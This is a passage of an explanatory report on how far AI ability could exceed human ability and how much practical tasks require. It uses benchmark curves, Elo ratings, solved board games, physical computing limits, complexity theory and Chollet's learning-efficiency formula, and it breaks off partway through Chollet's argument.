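# How much intelligence AI could reach, and how much practical tasks require

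## What it means for intelligence to have a ceiling and for a task to require it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. People often confuse the question of how able such machines could become with the question of how much ability a particular task needs. The answers can differ. Anyone who adds up a restaurant bill correctly has reached the best possible result, and a far more able machine would get the same total. But such a machine might do better than a person at finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

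Most writing about very capable AI starts by imagining a system far more intelligent than any human. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the term its usual definition. This report uses the word to mean an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Whether anyone can build such a system is a separate question from whether it would do a given job noticeably better than a competent person. Discussing the second question requires a few terms.

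### A curve of score against ability

*Maximum ability* is the highest level of performance across tasks that any AI system could reach within physical and computational limits. The other terms apply to one task at a time. The *task ceiling* is the best score that any person or system, however able, could achieve. The *task requirement* is the ability needed to do the task well enough for its purpose. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the task ceiling. *Marginal returns to intelligence* are how much the result improves when ability rises slightly and everything else stays fixed.

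All five fit on one drawing, here for an imaginary task.

```
score
 100% |                                   ********************M   task ceiling
  90% |                             **H***
  80% |                          ***
  70% |                        R*                                 good enough
  60% |                      **
  50% |                   ***
  40% |                 **
  30% |               **
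  20% |            ***
  10% |      ******
   0% |******
      +------------------------R------H-----------------------M--> ability
```

R marks the task requirement, H the best human, and M the maximum ability. Headroom is the vertical gap between H and the top line, here about ten points. Marginal returns are the steepness of the curve at a given point.

The S-shape is more than a sketch. AI researchers test their systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or exercises with known answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a curve of this kind to 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had earned on 38 benchmarks:

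`score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))`

C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *a* is a slope that is large when the questions are all about equally hard. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. At any score *s*, the steepness of the curve is *a* × *s* × (1 − *s*). This is 0.25*a* at a score of 50% and about 0.01*a* at 99%, so a small gain in capability raises the score about one twenty-fifth as much at 99% as at 50%. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes a capability index built on the same equation, warns that models of very different capability get similar scores near 0% or 100%.

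Real curves need not run from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that blind guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a flawless model below 100%. Chance can also keep a forecaster from a perfect score. The error that no predictor can remove, given the information available, is called *irreducible error*.

The equation doesn't determine where M lies. Epoch AI's index, like a chess rating, has no highest possible value, so any limit has to come from physics and computing. Moving M further to the right in the drawing doesn't raise the ceiling, so maximum ability could be very high even if people already do a particular task about as well as possible.

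Two tasks can have identical curves but very different requirements, because the position of R depends on the task being scored. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), contrasts an autopilot with a machine for making scientific breakthroughs. An autopilot that issues the right control inputs 99% of the time is useless, since all the value comes from getting the last fraction of a percent right. A system that produced a real breakthrough on one attempt in a hundred would transform science.

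### Four board games

Games make good first examples because the rules settle what counts as a perfect result. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, and a child can learn in an afternoon how never to lose. A superintelligence playing that child would draw. For the task of never losing, the level required, the level of the best human and the ceiling are the same, so headroom is zero.

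Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many for anyone to learn. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw under perfect play. They worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They also searched forwards from the opening for lines of play that reached one of these positions. Together, the two searches produced an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour. The computation began in 1989 and included one long break.

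The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to that ceiling. He lost three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program that the same group had built to challenge him. By 1996, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, Chinook was much stronger than every human player. Holding the world title required the ability to beat Tinsley, or whoever came next, which took slightly less than perfect play. Machines have since reached perfect play, so no future system, however able, can beat the 2007 strategy from the starting position. But the proof guarantees a draw and does not necessarily show how to win once an opponent blunders, so programs may still be able to get better at taking points from fallible people.

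Nobody has solved chess or Go, so the ceiling on skill in each game is unproven. Beating the human champion requires playing only slightly better than the champion, and programs passed that level long ago in both games. Lewis says the best chess engines would not lose to any person in any number of games. He attributes this less to brilliant moves than to the absence of errors, since losing at a high level takes a clear mistake and engines do not make them. Two engines that start from the normal position draw so reliably that tournament organisers start their games from lopsided positions to tell them apart. Play near the ceiling would look like this if perfect chess is a draw, but the draws do not prove that engines are near it.

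In Go, the best human players turned out to be far below the best possible play. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one in 2016. A year later, DeepMind reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten that version of AlphaGo 100 games to nil. Tinsley and Lee were each at the top of a game that people had studied for centuries, but no one could have told from their rank among other people how much better it was possible to play.

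### What a nearly full score conceals

The rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess turns this into arithmetic. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

`expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))`

A lead of 400 points makes the exponent −1 and the expected score 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, an *order of magnitude*, but raises the expected score by less, because the score cannot exceed 1.

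| Rating lead | Odds | Expected score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

Suppose Ben is rated 400 Elo points above Ann, and Cleo 400 above Ben. In a hundred games against Ann, Ben would score about 91 and Cleo about 99. Cleo would also score about 91 in a hundred games against Ben, so the results against Ann make Ben and Cleo look closer in skill than they are.

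Elo's formula has the same form as the benchmark curve, with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty, so a test can hide differences in ability just as a game against Ann can. Two AI systems that score 91% and 99% on an exam may differ enormously, but the exam is the wrong way to find out. Still, Ben is good enough for anyone who only needs Ann beaten. The difference becomes important when the task is harder or the opponent is stronger.

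### Fixed bars and moving ones

A *fixed-bar task* is one whose requirement does not depend on how able others are, such as translating a contract correctly or working out a company's payroll. An accurate translation stays accurate even if a better translator appears. In a *rival task*, such as trading shares or defending a computer network, an opponent's ability sets the requirement. An unchanged network defence can become inadequate overnight because the attackers have improved.

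Extra ability brings diminishing returns on a fixed-bar task once the worker is safely past the bar, with the remaining gains mostly in speed and cost, but on a rival task even a slight lead can be worth a great deal. Lewis gives the example of football, where the greatest players run and kick only a little better than ordinary professionals but win far more titles and earn far more money. One explanation he offers is that tournaments give nearly all the prizes to the winner, even when the winner is barely better.

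Tasks performed against a rival have ceilings too. Additional skill doesn't help against the perfect checkers strategy, and luck can limit the gains from skill well before play is perfect. Lewis observes that chance plays a larger role in poker and backgammon than in chess. Many occupations combine competitive tasks with tasks that have a fixed standard. For example, a lawyer must meet a fixed standard when drafting a will but competes against another lawyer in court.

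Elo ratings measure the odds of winning, so they do not carry over from contests to other work. If one AI model outscores another on programming puzzles 999 times in a thousand, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that does not make it a thousand times better at programming. The ability to win is nearly all that being good at a game means, but only part of being good at preparing a payroll or a contract.

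### Whether ability is one quantity

The drawing above puts ability on a single line, and several writers reject doing so. One is Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium. He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and observes that no scientific measure would settle the order. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities that trade off against one another, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He then asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence.

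His examples partly answer that question. If the squirrel and the calculator beat people at something, people are not at the limit of every ability. The remaining question is whether they are at the limit of the abilities that matter for a given purpose.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue for treating AI as a normal technology, raised a related objection in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think intelligence is poorly defined, especially when comparing species, and prefer to discuss power, the ability to modify one's environment. People have gained power through tools while their brains have stayed much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool and find no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it. They do accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

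Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the objection. To rate general intelligence with one number, someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each should count, and choose a rule for combining the results. Each step requires judgement, and equally reasonable judgements might yield very different ratings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", superhuman at some things and poor at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any person would make.

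Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, respond in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that it can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that these complications give no reason to expect AI to stop near the human range, because animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and people still outclass chimpanzees.

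*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day satire, had made the point earlier by "proving" that no machine can ever be larger than a person. It argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because nobody has said whether it refers to height, weight, volume or some other measure, and that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the satire against Narayanan and Kapoor. It grants that nobody can rank Mozart against Einstein by intelligence, but argues that anyone can rank Mozart against a tree shrew, just as anyone can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

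The joke works because when one thing exceeds another on every measure, it ranks higher however we weight the measures. A jumbo jet is longer, taller, heavier and more voluminous than a person, so we can call it larger without first agreeing on a definition of size. The satire therefore refutes the claim that "far more intelligent than people" could never mean anything. It does not show that AI will exceed people on every measure, and while AI is ahead on some and behind on others, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem is a real one. As for the human and the machine together, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that a person paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it, which makes the pair no stronger than the engine.

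Test results offer some evidence on how uneven AI abilities are. Language models (the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects (0.68) as between those in the same subject (0.79). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks to one common component, compared with 40–60% in typical human testing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

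That strong pattern does not necessarily mean that a single faculty lies behind the scores. Larger models tend to improve at many things at once, which would produce high correlations even without one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that needed separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, and the comprehension factor rose closely with model size. There are also exceptions to the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. These studies also compare models only with other models, so they do not show where a person would fall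 on the same scale.

Lewis also argues that even a reliable ranking does not show how large the gaps are. For example, a pupil who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better. A claim that AI could become "ten times as intelligent as people" likewise has no agreed unit of measurement.

Most of this difficulty does not arise for individual tasks. A forecast has a measurable error, a proof is either valid or invalid, and a drug trial has a result. For each task, one can ask how well the best people do, how well the purpose requires it to be done, and how much better anything could do, without first defining intelligence. Maximum ability is then a set of levels, one for each kind of task, and the single axis in the drawing represents ability at the task being considered.

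There are four views on what such an inquiry would find. Yudkowsky, Soares and the AI Futures Project think the maximum is far above human ability and that the difference would matter enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the ceiling on many important tasks. Others think a lack of data, experiments and physical inputs will limit progress before a lack of intelligence does. Kelly anticipated this view when he gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that progress requires only more thinking. Still others think the maximum hardly matters, because very many copies of an AI with roughly human ability would be enough to transform the economy and science.

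## The case that the maximum lies far above human ability

People who expect the maximum to lie far above human ability often begin with the brain's physical limits. It runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull small enough to pass through the birth canal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared its parts with those of a computer. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, whereas an ordinary processor goes through about two billion cycles in the same time. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while optical links carry them at close to the speed of light. A computer can also fill a warehouse, and its owner can add a second warehouse. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same comparison.

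People are also limited by how slowly speech passes on what they know. A surgeon with thirty years of practice cannot pass that skill to a student in an afternoon, but anyone with a trained AI model's files can copy the model and everything it has learned. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list advantages of this kind. A language model can take in several books in seconds. Its operators can pause it, move it to a faster machine, or pool what many copies have learned. These advantages grow as computers improve, while brains stay as they are. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. This condition matters because several of the advantages make AI systems faster or more numerous without making any one of them better at a hard problem.

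People can take in and give out only a little information, which may also have helped them. Genewein and colleagues report N. Lawrence's argument that this limit is why people form compact, general ideas about the world. A machine without this limit might never need such ideas and so might never form them. Training on human writing seems to give language models at least some of them, though Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is enough.

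### What evolution selected for

The AI Futures Project argues that it would be a coincidence if natural selection had stopped exactly at the best possible forecaster, because human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody gained any advantage from making the most accurate forecasts the evidence allows. It also mentions evidence, which it treats as unsettled, that selection for intelligence continued over the past 10,000 years in response to farming. If so, the brain had not reached its maximum on the savanna, and there is little reason to think one more short round of selection took it there.

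Bostrom went further, concluding from the same history that people are more likely to be near the bottom of the range of minds that can do science than near the top. He reasoned that the first species able to build a technological civilisation will probably start as soon as it is barely able to.

All this gives good reason to doubt that the maximum is at the human level, but it doesn't show how far above it the maximum lies. The argument is also stronger for algebra and programming, which are so recent that evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to them, than for seeing, balancing and chasing things, which selection has been improving in animals for hundreds of millions of years.

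People have been better than machines at learning from little experience. The AI Futures Project notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. This comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers spend seeing and moving before their first lesson. The project attributes the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of a given amount of experience. Because people differ widely in data efficiency, the project sees no reason why the human level should be the limit for machines.

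### Counting the room left in physics

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how far AI is from those limits, measured in *effective compute*, which is computation adjusted for better software. Halving the number of operations a program needs for the same result counts as doubling the hardware. The estimate adds up the orders of magnitude of improvement that remain in software, chip design and the number of chips.

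For the software part, Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). It assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29, guessing that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in the machine does as much as one in the brain, software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient at learning before it matched the brain.

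AI could also learn more efficiently than the brain does. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and they could learn from better material. The brain must also satisfy biological constraints that do not apply to software, and evolution's blind search is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate that these factors are worth another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding the first 5 orders of magnitude gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

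Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the limit for chips. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number erases eight bits, plus a few in the intermediate steps. Forethought rounds the total to ten.

```
limit:  3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per operation
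        = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule
today:  about 10^13 operations per joule
room:   3 × 10^19 ÷ 10^13 = 3 × 10^6, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude
```

The headline figure is a possible million-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of computing. Epoch AI estimated that only a 200-fold improvement is possible with the present way of making chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit.

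The number of chips depends on energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought states as 5. Capturing everything the Sun emits would multiply it by another billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

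| Source of gain | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

Without rounding, the last two totals would be 24 and 33, but the inputs are far too uncertain for the difference to matter. Forethought described this as a rough research note and warned that it had less confidence in the methods and conclusions. The calculation leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and Forethought expects that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do.

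Some parts of the estimate are better supported than others. Landauer's limit is well-established physics, and astronomers have measured the Sun's energy output. The 12 orders of magnitude for software, the largest single entry, have the weakest support. The first 5 depend on how much computing the brain does. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, or 10^24 to 10^25 operations over thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). Using the higher figure would take one order of magnitude off the total. The remaining 4 to 10 are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. That judgement relies partly on the evolutionary argument, so the estimate cannot independently support that argument.

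Matching the brain's learning efficiency would still be a gain of 5 orders of magnitude. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person and still had 10^29 operations available could do 100,000 human lifetimes' worth of learning.

AI might not get close to any of these limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) considers constraints that would limit AI much sooner, such as its need for power, cooling and data centres, all of which take time to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) criticises discussions that tacitly assume self-improving AI would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Improvement might end well below that level, and different self-improving systems might stop at different levels.

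### How efficient the brain already is

Forethought's figures also put the brain's energy efficiency far below the physical limit. A brain that does 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second on 20 watts gets between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^14 operations from each joule. That is 5 to 50 times as many as the chips in Forethought's calculation, but its Landauer figure is 60,000 to 600,000 times higher than the brain's.

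Jacob Cannell disputed that conclusion in a 2022 essay, *Brain Efficiency*. Landauer's limit gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but a working computer must also erase bits quickly and reliably, and must move signals from one place to another. Sending a signal along a wire uses energy along the wire's whole length. After accounting for these requirements, Cannell judged the brain to be close to the practical limit for a machine of its general kind. Critics replied that the laws of physics don't require signals to use as much energy as they do in wires, since optical links can carry them over long distances with much less. Genewein and colleagues also concede that biology may have an advantage in energy efficiency, because analog computation, which represents quantities by continuously varying signals, could in principle be more efficient than digital computation.

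If Cannell is right, the 6 orders of magnitude for chips would shrink to between 1 and 2, and the total for software and chips would fall from 18 to about 13 or 14. But the 200-fold gain that Epoch AI estimates is possible with present methods would take chips to 2 × 10^15 operations per joule, making them several times more efficient than the brain. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless a brain operation accomplishes more than a computer operation, and nobody knows how many computer operations one brain operation is worth.

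The dispute over the brain's efficiency has more to do with what it would cost for machines to surpass people than with whether they could. A brain runs on 20 watts, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Even if it were no more efficient than a brain, a machine with that much power could do far more computing than any person.

### From computation to ability

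None of these figures measures ability. Hutter warns against treating speed as intelligence. If a thinker and the surrounding world speed up by the same factor, the thinker makes exactly the same decisions. Speeding up only the thinker allows more thought before each decision, which should make the decisions better. But the thinker then receives less new information for each hour of thought, and there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed set of facts.

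*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a simple equation for the exchange between the two quantities:

`C(x) = C₀ × e^(κ(x − x₀))`

Here C is the compute needed to reach capability x, C₀ is the compute needed at a starting level x₀, and κ sets how fast the required compute grows. Each equal step in capability multiplies the required compute by the same factor. If that factor is ten, 12 orders of magnitude more compute allow 12 steps, and if it is a thousand, they allow four. The equation is an assumption chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured κ above the human level.

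Genewein and colleagues also leave the question open. Exponential growth in effective compute might produce steady gains in ability, exponential gains, or something in between. Simple rules for how models improve with computation have held over a limited range, but some have broken down outside it. Twelve steps could take a system far beyond the best human on one task and make almost no difference on another.

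We can be more definite about problems when we know how many steps they take to solve. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude for software are a trillionfold increase. Suppose a computer can perform a trillion steps, and then a trillion times as many. The table shows the largest problem it could solve before and after the increase, ignoring constant factors.

| How the number of steps grows with size *n* | Example | Size with 10^12 steps | Size with 10^24 steps |
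|---|---|---|---|
| 2^*n* | Trying every setting of *n* switches | 40 | 80 |
| 2^√*n* | Finding the shortest round trip through *n* points on a flat map | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| *n*³ | Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the textbook method | 10,000 | 100 million |
| *n* | Reading a list of *n* items | 10^12 | 10^24 |

When each additional element doubles the computation required, a trillionfold increase in computation adds only 40 elements, because 2^40 is about a trillion. Even Forethought's full 32 orders of magnitude would add about 106. The trillionfold increase quadruples the size of the round trip and multiplies the size of the grids by 10,000.

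The rows differ because their problems differ in structure. An algorithm can use the geometry of points on a map to rule out enormous numbers of routes without checking them, but when switches have no pattern, the only option is to try the combinations. More hardware moves a problem to the right along its row, while a better idea can move it down to a row that needs less computation. Greater ability could contribute largely through better ideas, so the table understates the gain wherever there is still structure to find.

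### What complexity theory rules out

One of the main objections to expecting machines far more intelligent than people comes from computational complexity, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a 2016 argument by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that a runaway growth of machine intelligence is far from inevitable. His reasons included diminishing returns, possible limits on intelligence itself, and computational complexity. If the time needed to solve a timetabling problem grows exponentially with its size, it does so even for a brilliant scheduler.

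The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. In 3-SAT, each condition requires at least one of three statements about the variables to be true. There are 2^*n* settings of *n* variables, so trying them all doubles the computation with each extra variable. The best established methods for the hardest cases multiply it by about 1.31 instead. With a trillion times more computation, they can handle about 100 more variables, compared with about 40 more for trying every setting.

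For 27 years, most researchers assumed this growth was unavoidable. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. Researchers used it in hundreds of papers to show that other problems must be hard too.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a disproof, and Anthropic soon released its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog of Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

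`(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)`

for *n* variables and *m* conditions. The exponent still grows with *n*, but slightly more slowly than *n* itself, so no fixed *c* can work. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI had checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Impagliazzo, Paturi and a third theorist, Ryan Williams, agreed to examine it, but asked readers not to take their involvement as certification. The blog post, published two days after the announcement, came from someone who had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was finished. By then, two other researchers had posted simpler proofs.

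Arguments that complexity limits machine intelligence usually rely on conjectures that certain problems are hard, which are widely believed but unproven. To prove that a problem is hard, a mathematician has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) criticises a claimed proof about SAT for making an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Still, very few experts expect SAT to turn out to be easy.

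But the new algorithm barely changes the limit. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of the affected results hold almost unchanged under an older and weaker assumption, the satisfiability hypothesis of 1990. For 3-SAT, that hypothesis rules out any algorithm with an exponent as small as *n*^0.99, or *n* to any other fixed power below 1, and the new algorithm does not achieve this. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) also identifies several hard problems whose solutions must form a single connected network, and reports no known way to extend even this slight improvement to them.

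Anthropic's method brings no practical gain, because the computation needed for the hardest cases still grows exponentially at any size that someone could write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how large a problem must be before the method beats the older ones. Even after his improvements, which he developed with Anthropic's Claude models, general 3-SAT problems would need about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. He also argued that no method in the broad family he studied could beat the older ones below about 2^6000 variables.

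### Why worst cases often matter less than they seem to

All these results concern the worst case, and useful problems are seldom that hard. Circuit designers use SAT programs to check that a chip computes what it should, and colleges can use them to timetable exams. *The wonderful world of SAT solvers* (2021), an article in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's student newspaper, *The Polytechnic*, explains how such programs avoid most of the search. If a condition requires A or B, and the program has already set A to false, B must be true. That may settle another condition, which may settle several more. Real problems can have thousands or even millions of conditions, but they contain many such chains because the conditions serve a purpose in a design or timetable.

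Many tasks also do not require the best answer. Hutter points out that perfect chess would require searching every line of play to the end, which is impractical, yet chess engines beat people without doing so. Similarly, a route 1% longer than the shortest is good enough for a delivery firm. Human planners cannot solve the routing problem exactly either, so the complexity of an exact solution is weak evidence of how far a machine could surpass them.

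This reply has limits. Brunner and colleagues show that, under the satisfiability hypothesis, there are problems for which even a good approximation takes nearly exponential time in the worst case. People also make some problems hard on purpose. Someone who encrypts a file with a random key wants to leave an attacker no better method than guessing. Forethought's 32 orders of magnitude would let the attacker try keys about 106 bits longer, but the defender can cancel that by lengthening the key from 128 bits to 256. An able attacker would instead look for a flaw in the design or in the people using it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the October disproofs do not directly break existing encryption.

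Complexity theory therefore severely limits the gains on some tasks, but it gives no reason to place the maximum near the human level. Exponential growth in the computation required limits people too, and an unaided person reaches that limit on an unstructured search long before a computer does. Arguing that people are near the ceiling on a particular task requires evidence about that task.

### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

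Hutter asked whether there is a greatest possible intelligence at all. He used a definition that he had developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematical form, the score of an agent π is

`Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)`

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is how well the agent can expect to do in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. The score lies between 0 and 1, and one theoretical agent, called AIXI, achieves the maximum. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

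By this measure, intelligence has an upper bound. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation it requires is impossible to complete, but better and better systems could approach its score. Hutter compares this with chess, where perfect play exists but is out of practical reach. He also shows that intelligence can appear unlimited because of the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's intelligence is *I*, with perfect play at 1, then rescaling it as 1/(1 − *I*) gives a number that rises towards infinity as the program approaches perfection, even though its play improves only slightly.

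Even if a measure of intelligence has a maximum score, small differences in score can have large effects. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which one survives or gains power, much as a split second decides a race. This would apply to tasks where agents compete, but not to tasks that only require meeting a fixed standard.

The bound also has little bearing on people unless one accepts how the score weights environments. Most environments in the sum have no connection with anything people care about. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, consider limiting the measure to tasks of present and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. They add that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and that a fair comparison would have to give AIXI the same training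 data.

Hutter was most cautious about where humans fall on his scale. People are more intelligent than dogs and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he saw no good argument that the sequence ends with people, or even close to them. But he noted that behaviour once called irrational has often turned out to be sensible when someone identified the goal it served. He doubted that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, but could not rule it out.

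## The case that people already perform many tasks almost as well as possible

Hutter could not rule out that people are nearly optimal, and some writers think they are in certain respects. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks people learn almost as efficiently as possible. Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, thinks people are nearly optimal at everyday judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think so about particular tasks such as forecasting elections. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. For example, someone who learns slowly can still do an easy task as well as possible, and someone who learns very efficiently will forecast elections badly if they have never studied them.

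### Learning as a conversion ratio

In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet argued that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people wrongly picture it as something like height, which could increase without end. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, more work hardly changes it.

The ratio comes from a paper he wrote in 2019, which separates intelligence from skill. A chess program may play superbly because its programmers gave it their own knowledge, or because it practised on millions of games. Neither shows that it could pick up an unfamiliar game quickly. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires new skills:

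`I = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E) ]`

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and w is the value we place on solving it. C is a course of training, p(C) is its probability, and the sum covers every course that brings the learner up to θ. The other three quantities are measured against the shortest program that could do the task at that level. P, for priors, is the share of that program's content the learner has before training. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the learner meets during training, on the same scale. G, the difficulty of generalising, is the share that would still be missing given both the untrained learner and the simplest program that handles every training example. If practice covers every case that can come up, as it can in noughts and crosses, G is zero and mastering the game shows no intelligence.

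The formula suggests why the ratio would have a limit. Suppose Dan and Eva learn a card game for which G is 0.6, and both start with a fifth of what they need, so P is 0.2. Leaving luck aside, the other four-fifths must come from practice. Eva absorbs everything the first time she meets it, so her E is 0.8 and her ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. Dan has to meet the same facts repeatedly, so his E is 2.2 and his ratio is 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25. Nobody with the same start can have a higher ratio than Eva, because she wastes no practice. Chollet's nearly round ball corresponds to a learner with an E of 0.9, who would have a ratio of about 0.55 and could improve it by only 10%.

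His argument then has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.
2. That efficiency has a maximum.
3. Capable people have not reached the maximum, but they are close to it.
4. Machines will also think faster and remember more, but people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

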